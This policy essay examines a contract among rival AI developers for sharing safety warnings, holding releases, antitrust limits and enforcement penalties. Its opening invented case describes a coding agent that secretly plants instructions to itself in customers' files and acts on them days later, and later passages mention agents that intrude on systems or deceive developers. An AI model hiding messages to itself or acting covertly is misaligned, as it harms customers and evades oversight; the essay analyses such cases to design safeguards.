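### An invented warning

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have signed the agreement. Alder's staff use Birch's coding agent and notice that it sometimes hides instructions to itself in customers' files and follows them days later. Birch plans to release a stronger version on Monday 22 March 2027.

Alder sends its warning on Monday 1 March, with logs of four cases. Birch's safety officer acknowledges it the next morning. On Thursday Alder's engineers talk to Birch's and show them how to reproduce the behaviour. On Monday 8 March Birch replies in writing that it saw the behaviour in 3 of 200 trials of the current model and in none of 200 trials of the new one, and that it will release the new model as planned.

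Alder isn't satisfied, partly because Birch's list of tests shows that all the trials used small, simple projects. On Wednesday 10 March it refers the warning to the panel, whose three members both companies had approved when they signed the agreement. The panel runs the new model 2,000 times on copies of ordinary customer projects and sees the behaviour in 12 of them. It upholds the warning on Wednesday 17 March, and the hold begins.

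Birch notifies the government on Thursday, and the chief executives meet on Friday. Birch's chief executive still thinks the panel is wrong but can't release the model on Monday without obviously breaching the contract. Birch's engineers add software that scans every file the agent writes. The panel repeats its 2,000 runs, finds nothing and lifts the hold on 26 March. Birch releases the model on the 29th, a week late.

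Birch may have been honest throughout. If the true rate was 12 in 2,000, or 0.6 per cent, 200 trials had a 30 per cent chance of showing nothing. The contract required Birch to list its tests, so Alder could see what was missing without anyone having to decide whether Birch had chosen easy ones on purpose.

The example also shows a weakness in the timetable, because the hold began more than two weeks after the warning. If Alder had noticed the behaviour on 10 March, the panel would have reported on 26 March, four days after the release. The panel's chair therefore needs the power to order a provisional hold when a release is imminent and the logs alone suggest a risk of serious harm.

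### Why the hold is the hard case

It makes sense to start with holds on releases, which are easy to verify because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. A hold on training is much harder to check. The contract could forbid further training of the model whose digital fingerprint the developer has deposited, but the developer could start a similar run under another name. An auditor who could see which jobs were running on which chips would probably notice a large run, but might struggle to tell whether it was the forbidden one.

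The greater obstacle is that a hold costs the developer sales while its rivals carry on. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed spreading that cost. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
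3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. The developers study the capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step, in which other developers pause related work, matters most because the developer that discovers a danger no longer falls behind for admitting it. But a company can then lose weeks of work over a flaw in another company's model, so every member has a reason to argue that its own work isn't "related". Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, in which the pressure to pause comes from public opinion, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or the law. They thought the idea was promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, especially competition law.

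No group of developers appears to have adopted any version of this procedure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Each company's promise covered only its own models, so it didn't oblige any company to stop because of a rival's model.

Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

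Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons: governments had been slow to act, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, and its thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

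A pact between rivals would address the complaint about competitors but not the complaint about thresholds. If a hold depended on whether an AI model had crossed a threshold, the members would face the same ambiguity, with more money and lawyers involved. The hold in the model procedure therefore depends on whether the panel has upheld a warning, a fact nobody can dispute even if the panel's ruling is wrong.

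Anthropic could also drop its promise by publishing a new version of its policy. Under a contract, it would have had to persuade the other members to release it from the promise.

Two current policies contain clauses that depend on what competitors do, and they work in opposite directions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix of commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that these are meant to keep the company in line with its recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge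 the adjustment and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's clause can make it more careful when its rivals are. OpenAI's clause can lead it to take less care if a rival acts carelessly. Together, the clauses could amplify one company's bad decision. If a developer outside the pact released a dangerous model, OpenAI might relax its requirements, and Anthropic might then conclude that its conditional commitments no longer applied.

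In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think no company can credibly slow down alone.

Developers have nevertheless been through holds. OpenAI suspended a large training run in August and restarted it before the end of the month. According to Nolan, Anthropic took two models offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and government officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases suggest that developers can survive a hold of a few weeks, though it is painful, but they aren't evidence that a developer would accept one at a competitor's request.

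### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Each will move its own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

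*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes talks that began in the summer and stayed secret for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

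Under the model procedure, members notify the government near the end, but these companies went to it promptly, which was sensible for this danger. Birch is responsible for fixing flaws in its own agent, but no AI developer owns the mathematics of encryption, and thousands of organizations have to replace it. A contract should therefore let members skip the earlier steps when the flaw is in something outsiders own.

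The companies haven't disclosed whether they told each other before they told the government, found the same weaknesses, or compared technical details. It is also unknown who proposed the first half of 2027 and whether any contract binds them to it. Each company could have dealt only with officials until they drafted the statement. The case is good evidence that rivals can agree on wording and a rough date, but weak evidence that they warn each other.

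The shared date is also easy to accept because it covers each company's own computers, allows six months of leeway and doesn't delay any product. In the same statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Public disclosure went badly at first. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that two days later US agencies revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". VandeHei reports that the NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. The same day, eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum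 cryptography* (2026), which gave no date for the switch.

Outsiders struggled to tell the two discoveries apart. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the speculation that followed, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Cryptocurrencies plunged (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The reassuring joint statement came three days after the alarming one. An escalation procedure could avoid some of this by requiring the parties to agree on a short public statement as soon as they agree to keep something secret, in case the news comes out early.

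Anthropic's conduct suggests a workable rule about what to keep secret. It withheld its methods only when the weakness was in cryptography that people rely on now. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two other attacks, neither of which affected any system in use, and in November Anthropic published the theoretical attack too.

### Seven months of silence about Spectre and Meltdown

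Security researchers have kept secrets like this for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. The deadline works without a court to enforce it because the finder can publish whether or not the maker is ready.

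The best-known test of the practice began in June 2017, when Project Zero told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm about the flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. Together, they affected most modern processors and could let a malicious program read passwords and other secrets from a computer's memory. Other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology in Austria, found the flaws independently. Fixing them required changes to operating systems as well as chips, so the group that knew about them grew to include Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and some Linux developers. Google extended its deadline twice, finally to 9 January 2018.

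The companies chose whom to tell, and their choices were hard to defend. Intel later told Congress that it hadn't informed US cybersecurity officials before the news became public because it had no sign that attackers had used the flaws. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, learned about the flaws when the public did. Their users were therefore exposed while the biggest companies were already working on repairs.

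The secret leaked because Linux developers work on repairs in public, and observers noticed them rushing through a major change with little explanation. In late December, an AMD engineer wrote in a public message that AMD's chips didn't need the change, for a technical reason that hinted at the flaw. The technology site *The Register* pieced together much of the story on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days early.

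Intel and AMD compete fiercely, as do the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it is encouraging that they kept a very valuable secret for seven months. But the embargo didn't require anyone to stop selling anything. In October 2017, four months after Project Zero's warning, Intel launched a new generation of processors that had the flaws.

Disclosure of this kind is therefore a medium-strength precedent for warnings, confidential repairs and a shared date, but a weak one for a hold at a competitor's request. Rival AI developers have begun to adopt this kind of disclosure. In June 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped found Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) describes as a shared response team with a single disclosure process for flaws in critical open-source software. Like the cryptography case, Akrites concerns products that none of the three has to withdraw from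 sale.

The embargo also suggests two clauses for an AI agreement. First, the members should decide in advance which outsiders will hear about a danger, so that no member favours its best customers during a crisis. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the 2026 discovery through classified channels. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that his company had been briefed. Nobody has published the rule used to choose either of them. Second, the members should assume that repairs will be visible, and plan to publish early if somebody works out what the repairs are for.

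### False alarms

The steps before the hold take up staff time and may reveal some technical detail, but they put a developer at little competitive disadvantage. A hold puts the developer at a large disadvantage, so a rival might raise a false alarm to delay a competitor's launch.

Suppose a delay is worth *G* to the rival and the panel wrongly upholds a false alarm with probability *q*. If the panel rejects it, the panel recognizes bad faith with probability *d* and the rival pays a penalty *F*. The false alarm doesn't pay if:

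(1 − *q*) × *d* × *F* > *q* × *G*

If a two-week delay is worth $50 million, and the panel errs in one case in ten and recognizes bad faith in half of the cases it decides correctly, the penalty for bad faith has to exceed about $11 million to deter it. A penalty that large would also frighten companies whose engineers are honest, because those companies can't be sure that a panel will believe them.

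It would be better to reduce what a rival can gain from a hold. Coordinated pausing does this by making everyone stop, but a company about to launch its own model would then hesitate to warn anybody. A milder rule would bar the company that raised the alarm from bringing its own launch forward during the hold, though competition law may not allow rivals to agree even to that. The contract could also require logs that the panel can reproduce, make a company pay the panel's fees when its warning fails, and limit each member to two failed referrals a year. None of these rules stops developers outside the pact from gaining customers during a hold.

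Honest mistakes would probably be more common than sabotage. Suppose members refer 20 warnings in a year, four are right, and the panel judges nine in ten correctly. On average, it would uphold 3.6 real warnings and 1.6 false ones, so nearly a third of all holds would be unnecessary. A stricter panel would order fewer unnecessary holds but miss more real dangers. Short holds reduce the harm from unnecessary ones, so a hold should expire after 14 days unless the panel finds new reasons to renew it.

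## What competition law allows rivals to share and agree

Birch, the invented developer, kept its new coding agent off the market for a week under a contract with its competitor Alder. Customers had to wait, and some may have bought Alder's product instead. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop such agreements between competitors. Duties to share information carry less legal risk because they don't keep any product off the market, but courts have also punished competitors for sharing too much.

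### Agreements to hold a product back

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits and asks whether the companies could have achieved those benefits with less harm. A few kinds are illegal "per se", so courts won't consider any justification for them. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and that a joint pause in developing or releasing models takes the same form.

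Safety may not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers defending a hold would have to make a similar argument, that competition itself is dangerous. Developers defending incident reports could instead argue that shared warnings improve everyone's products, which courts accept as a benefit to competition.

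The per se rule has exceptions. Felstead quotes the rule from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, but the court didn't apply it there because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some restrictions. The court instead struck down the limits under the rule of reason. AI developers would find that exception hard to use because each can build and sell a model alone.

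Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty works similarly. Some agreements restrict competition "by object", so the European Commission doesn't have to prove harm. Unlike American defendants in a per se case, the companies can still ask for an exemption. They must show that the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. A 14-day hold on a model that an independent panel has found dangerous has some chance of passing that test, much more than an open-ended pause by every developer. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

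An illegal promise is also of little use to the company that receives it. Article 101 makes prohibited agreements void, and American courts won't order anyone to perform a promise that breaks the Sherman Act. If Birch had released its agent during the hold, Alder might have had no remedy.

### What rivals may tell each other

Two Supreme Court cases about timber show how American law distinguishes legal from illegal information sharing between competitors. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), hardwood producers reported their sales, production and stocks to a trade association, which circulated each company's figures and urged members not to produce too much. The Court found this illegal. Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, it allowed an association to circulate average costs and past sales, because the figures didn't identify current customers and the association made its statistics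 public.

Later cases also considered the structure of the market. In *Container Corporation* (1969), a few box makers that dominated sales in the south-eastern United States told each other, on request, what they had last charged a customer. The court held this illegal even though nobody had agreed on a price. In *United States Gypsum* (1978), it confirmed that exchanging information isn't illegal per se, and that legality depends on how concentrated the industry is and what the companies exchange.

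European courts are at least as strict about concentrated markets. Tractor makers in Britain exchanged records of how many tractors each company had sold, down to individual dealers' territories. The exchange didn't cover prices, but the European Commission banned it in 1992, and the EU's highest court rejected John Deere's appeal in 1998. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the same court held that a single meeting can be enough for a violation. It also presumes that a company that stays in the market uses what it heard.

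Frontier AI is a concentrated industry, so judges would look closely at any exchange between developers. The grades below are estimates based on these cases.

| What developers share or agree | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Anonymized reports of past incidents and near misses** | Low | They describe technical failures and say nothing about prices or plans |
| **Incident reports that name the company** | Low to medium | They may reveal an unreleased model |
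| **Conclusions from one outside tester** | Low to medium | Competitors don't see the model, but may learn that a launch is near |
| **Quarterly totals of capability forecasts** | Medium | They concern the future, and few companies contribute |
| **A fixed testing period before every release** | Medium to high | It sets a minimum delay for all products |
| **Tests of each other's unreleased models** | High | Each company sees its rivals' next products |
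| **Launch dates and training plans** | High | They tell a company how hard it needs to compete |
| **An agreed hold on release or training** | Highest | It limits output directly |

Sharing launch dates is risky because it can reduce the pressure to compete. If OpenAI knows that no competitor will release a major model before June, it can keep selling its old one until then. A report that a contractor left a test connected to the internet doesn't reduce that pressure. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, exchanging information about future product features that matter to consumers can be a restriction by object.

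The legal risk in the testing period is easier to overlook. If the members adopt the suggested 20 business days for joint evaluation, competitors would be agreeing not to launch any model within four weeks of handing it over. They would have a good defence, since testing takes time and each company still chooses when to start, but it would be safer to let the outside tester set the length of each test. Alder's promise not to bring its own launch forward while Birch is on hold would be much harder to defend, because it restricts a product in which nobody has found a fault. The members should leave that promise out, even though it would discourage false alarms.

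The legal risk of a hold also depends on its design. Felstead sees little risk when each company decides for itself to pause, but a serious risk of per se illegality when companies sign a formal pausing agreement. Having each developer contract separately with the same auditor is more defensible, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. By this reasoning, a hold on Birch's model alone is legally safer than coordinated pausing, but it gives Birch's competitors the advantage that pausing together was meant to remove.

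Felstead also points out that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause effective prove that the competitors had an agreement. This is a real obstacle for holds, but precise terms probably help defend duties to share information, because they show a judge how little the companies agreed to exchange.

Penalties for breaking a sharing duty carry a smaller risk. American courts have treated some joint refusals to deal with a competitor as illegal boycotts. But in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a buyers' cooperative to expel a member as long as the cooperative didn't control something the member needed to compete. Developers could come to need safety warnings to compete, which is another reason to keep sending urgent ones to a member that breaks its duties.

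### The car makers' agreement on smog

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had been cooperating on pollution since the 1950s, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on control devices without charge. To the public this looked like a generous response to the smog over Los Angeles.

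The government also alleged that the companies had agreed not to get ahead of one another. It said that in 1961 they decided not to fit a simple device for controlling crankcase fumes to cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have done so a year earlier and some were willing to, and that in 1964 they agreed to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. California then approved devices made by other companies, which meant the law required exhaust controls on the 1966 models, and the car makers complied.

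The companies settled that autumn without a trial or any admission, so the allegations remain unproven. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential technical information about those controls.

The Commission proved a similar case in Europe. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler, which had reported the cartel, paid no fine. The three companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete on doing so. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks.

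AI developers could make the same mistake if they agreed on a common safeguard and promised that none would adopt a stronger one until all were ready. That promise would remove each company's reason to be first, even though it might look like an orderly way to raise standards. A safety pact should therefore set minimum duties and leave every member free to do more, and to do it sooner, without asking the others.

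Agreeing to stricter standards can also attract an investigation. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an inquiry into four car makers that had agreed with California to meet tighter emission limits than the federal government wanted. It closed the inquiry the next year without taking action.

### Which protections are in force

| Protection | What it offers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
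| **Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015** | An antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threats and defences | Lapsed in October 2025, then revived; the last extension ran to 30 September 2026, so it protects nobody now unless Congress has renewed it |
| **National Cooperative Research and Production Act** | The rule of reason for joint research, and lower damages | In force, with no expiry date |
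| **Business review letters** | The Justice Department's view of a planned agreement | Available |
| **US guidelines on competitor collaboration (2000)** | General advice and some safe zones | Withdrawn in December 2024; a replacement is in preparation |
| **EU guidelines on cooperation between competitors (2023)** | General advice, and a safe zone for some standards | In force |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is the closest fit for the duty to report incidents. Its exemption covers information about security flaws and methods of attack that companies share for cybersecurity purposes. That would cover many jailbreaks and most of the 2026 intrusions, but probably not a model that deceives its developer or gives good advice on making a pathogen. The Act also excludes "information regarding future competitive planning", so it doesn't protect the exchange of launch dates. Because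 Congress has let the Act lapse before, a contract should be written to be lawful without it.

The research statute, known as the NCRPA, dates from 1984, and Congress later extended it to joint production and standards bodies. It covers joint research and testing, and the information the partners need to exchange for that work. If they notify the government within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Suppose a court found that a venture had cost each of ten million subscribers $2 a month for six months. The damages would be $120 million instead of $360 million, and each member could be liable for the whole sum. But the statute doesn't cover an agreement to limit sales, and its protection for standards bodies doesn't extend to their member companies.

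A business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to sue over a plan they have described, would help most with the remaining doubts. The department has approved plans to share information about cyber threats this way, including one for electricity companies in 2000. In 2014 the department and the FTC, which also enforces antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of this kind is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They don't appear to have withdrawn the statement. A letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. It is also available only for conduct that hasn't started, so it may come too late for the safety work that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already begun by September.

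New guidelines could also reduce the uncertainty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the Justice Department and the FTC were updating the 2000 guidelines. Felstead notes that several submissions to the agencies' inquiry asked them to protect safety work between AI developers, and recommends that the new guidelines describe when a pausing arrangement would fall under the rule of reason.

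The EU's safe harbour for standards applies to standards that any company can help write and that nobody has to follow, so it wouldn't cover a pact that binds its members to a process duty. Such a pact isn't automatically illegal in the EU, but its members would have to assess its effects on competition themselves.

### The dispute over an exemption

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. It didn't call for a halt to training. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

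It called for rival companies to admit embedded evaluators and agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". It also called for governments to require the evaluators, support the kinds of coordination that are "legally challenging", and negotiate with authoritarian states. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the agreements Amodei hoped those negotiations would produce. They range from a ban on uses such as making biological weapons, which would be the easiest to agree on, to a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

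On antitrust, Amodei wanted the US government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the company would welcome a federal framework but didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

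These positions conflict less than they appear to. Companies can start sharing incident reports and test results under existing law, as Altman implied, but a joint limit on the rate of progress would be very risky without legal protection. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

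David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, rejected the request. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability to discipline them, rather than a system of government approval. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt 2026) presents his reply as proof that the companies don't need Washington's permission.

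Sacks is right about the law, since section 1 applies only to agreements and any company may slow down by itself. In practice, though, a company that slows down alone may just let a competitor take the lead. Liability would partly address this by giving each company its own reason to be careful, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They propose structuring safety talks without one until Washington has what they consider real leadership. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world"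 in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

Amodei's essay asked for a narrow waiver for conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would cover the duties to share information, though most of those duties don't need one. Only the broad exemption would make joint holds legally safe, but it would also be the most useful to companies that want to protect their lead.

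On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports and contains no internal documents. The plaintiffs allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They accept that each company may slow down by itself and that all of them may ask Congress for an exemption.

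The complaint's evidence of an agreement looks weak, because the replies that Huamani quotes endorse slowing down without naming a rate, a date or a model. But the complaint also treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accept that argument, a company that honestly asks whether a plan is legal creates evidence against itself. Even a weak case can take years to defend, and Felstead expects that prospect alone to deter some companies from safety work that a court would have allowed.

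The legal disagreement is about what companies may do together, particularly whether safety can count in their favour. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. Some thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation, but one argued that *Professional Engineers* may bar judges from weighing safety against competition. Guidance could settle much of this uncertainty for the sharing duties. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, prefer a statute and describe a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

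The deeper disagreement is about trust. Amodei thinks the leading companies can help set the pace if outsiders check them. Ferguson, the plaintiffs, and Hanley and Rao suspect that companies that agree to slow down will mainly protect themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Experience partly supports the sceptics. In 1980 makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 recruits, who voted down a proposal to allow plastic conduit in buildings. The steel makers argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. The Supreme Court let the verdict against them stand in *Allied Tube* (1988).

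A statute would avoid much of the disagreement about trust, because the government would set the pace. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, since a company that obeys a binding law isn't conspiring with its competitors. Amodei moved toward this approach in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI.

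### Safeguards to write into the contract

Until Congress acts, careful drafting can keep the sharing duties at low or medium risk. The contract should include:

- **Outside counsel:** an antitrust lawyer who works for none of the members approves the agenda of every meeting, attends it, keeps minutes, and can end it.
- **A neutral intermediary:** members send raw reports to the intermediary, which passes on only what others need to protect people or systems.
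- **Aggregation:** the intermediary publishes figures about future plans only as totals.
- **Delay:** it holds commercial statistics for at least three months but sends urgent technical warnings at once.
- **Banned subjects:** members may not discuss prices, customers, launch dates, training schedules or purchases of chips.
- **Separate staff:** safety and security engineers receive the reports, and people who set prices or plan products don't.
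- **Independence:** each member decides for itself what to release and may always exceed the agreed precautions.
- **Open membership:** any frontier developer can join on the same published terms.

Aggregation is harder with so few companies. American health-care guidance that the agencies withdrew in 2023 still offers a useful rule of thumb for surveys of prices and costs: an outside body collects the data, the figures are at least three months old, at least five companies contribute, and none accounts for more than a quarter of any figure. A pact with six members would have enough contributors, but its total for tests run would break the rule if one company ran half of them. Totals also reveal more to members than to outsiders. If the intermediary reports that two of six members expect to cross a threshold within six months, each of those two learns that exactly one of its five competitors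 expects the same.

The ban on discussing launch dates conflicts with some of the duties. Members can't give notice that a model is about to enter internal use, or refer an imminent release to a panel, without revealing something about timing. The contract should allow members to share those dates only with the intermediary and the panel, and should limit what a competitor is told to what it needs to act. Alder, for example, needs to know that the panel is examining its warning but not when Birch had planned to launch.

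The hold should be in a separate contract, so that the duties to report and test are more likely to survive if a court strikes the hold down. The members could sign the sharing agreement now, ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on the hold, and make the hold contract take effect only if the answer is favourable or Congress passes a law permitting the hold.

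## Who could enforce the duties, and with what penalties

Suppose Birch signs the sharing agreement and then spends six weeks hiding an intrusion by its coding agent, until the victim tells Alder. The agreement gives Alder a right to complain, but somebody has to obtain Birch's logs, decide when Birch knew about the intrusion, and impose a penalty large enough that Birch would rather have reported it.

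### Four possible enforcers

| Enforcer | Evidence it can compel | Speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Courts** | Documents and testimony from both companies, and from victims and contractors | Days for an emergency order, usually years for a judgment | Weak: filings are public unless a judge seals them |
| **Private arbitration** | Whatever the contract promises; little from outsiders | Weeks for an emergency order, months or longer for a final award | Good, unless the loser refuses to pay |
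| **Industry body** | Members' records, if the membership agreement allows it | Days to months | Good towards the public, but its staff hold every rival's secrets |
| **Government** | Nearly anything from anyone within its reach | Hours in an emergency, years to pass a law | Good for classified material, mixed for the rest |

A court's clear advantage in the Birch case is that it can order the victim and any testing contractor to hand over their records. Its main weakness is that it is slow. An American civil case often takes two or three years to reach trial, and Birch would have replaced the model several times by then. Alder might also have to describe the flaw in a public filing.

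Arbitration is faster and more private. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, which many companies use, an emergency arbitrator normally decides within 15 days of receiving the file, and a simplified procedure has a six-month target for the final award. An arbitrator can't have the police seize Birch's logs, but can assume that missing logs would have hurt Birch's case. More than 170 countries, including China, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards with few exceptions.

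Courts and arbitrators act only when someone complains. A developer with unreported near misses may decide not to complain about another, and in a group of six, all of them could make the same choice. An industry body can open an investigation without a complaint. This is probably the best reason to have such a body, although it can only inspect what its members have agreed to show it.

A government can act without the developers' agreement. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 without relying on a contract. But a government's interest can change quickly. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that on 14 September President Trump dismissed fears of existential danger from AI as "a hoax". Two weeks later he hosted the signing of the White House Accord.

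A pact could use several enforcers in turn. The industry body would investigate, an arbitrator would rule on disputed cases, and a court would collect any penalty the loser didn't pay.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose that hiding the intrusion is worth $50 million to Birch, perhaps because it keeps a large customer, and that the other members discover one hidden event in five. Let *G* be the gain from hiding, *p* the chance of discovery, *F* the penalty and *L* what Birch loses if the others expel it. Hiding doesn't pay if:

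*p* × (*F* + *L*) ≥ *G*, which means *F* ≥ *G*/*p* − *L*

If the penalty is the only deterrent, *F* must be at least $50 million divided by 0.2, or $250 million. If expulsion also costs Birch $100 million in lost warnings and research, the penalty needed falls to $150 million. If audits then raise the chance of discovery to 0.5, the expected loss from expulsion is $50 million, which is just enough to deter Birch without any penalty.

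| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed without expulsion | Penalty needed with expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | $500 million | $400 million |
| **0.2** | $250 million | $150 million |
| **One in three** | $150 million | $50 million |
| **0.5** | $100 million | None |

The calculation assumes that Birch knows the odds, cares only about money, keeps the $50 million even after discovery, and regards a one-in-five chance of losing $250 million as no worse than a certain loss of $50 million. It also assumes that the others always carry out the punishment. This is the most doubtful assumption, because expelling a rival makes everyone else less safe. If Birch thinks they would expel it only half the time, the penalty needed at a 0.2 chance of discovery rises from $150 million to $200 million. A careful pact would also keep sending urgent warnings to an expelled member, which would reduce Birch's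 loss from expulsion.

Better detection is the most attractive way to reduce the penalty, because large penalties make companies less candid. Auditors would have to read half of Birch's records to have an even chance of catching it if it had hidden one event, but only 13 per cent if it had hidden five in separate files.

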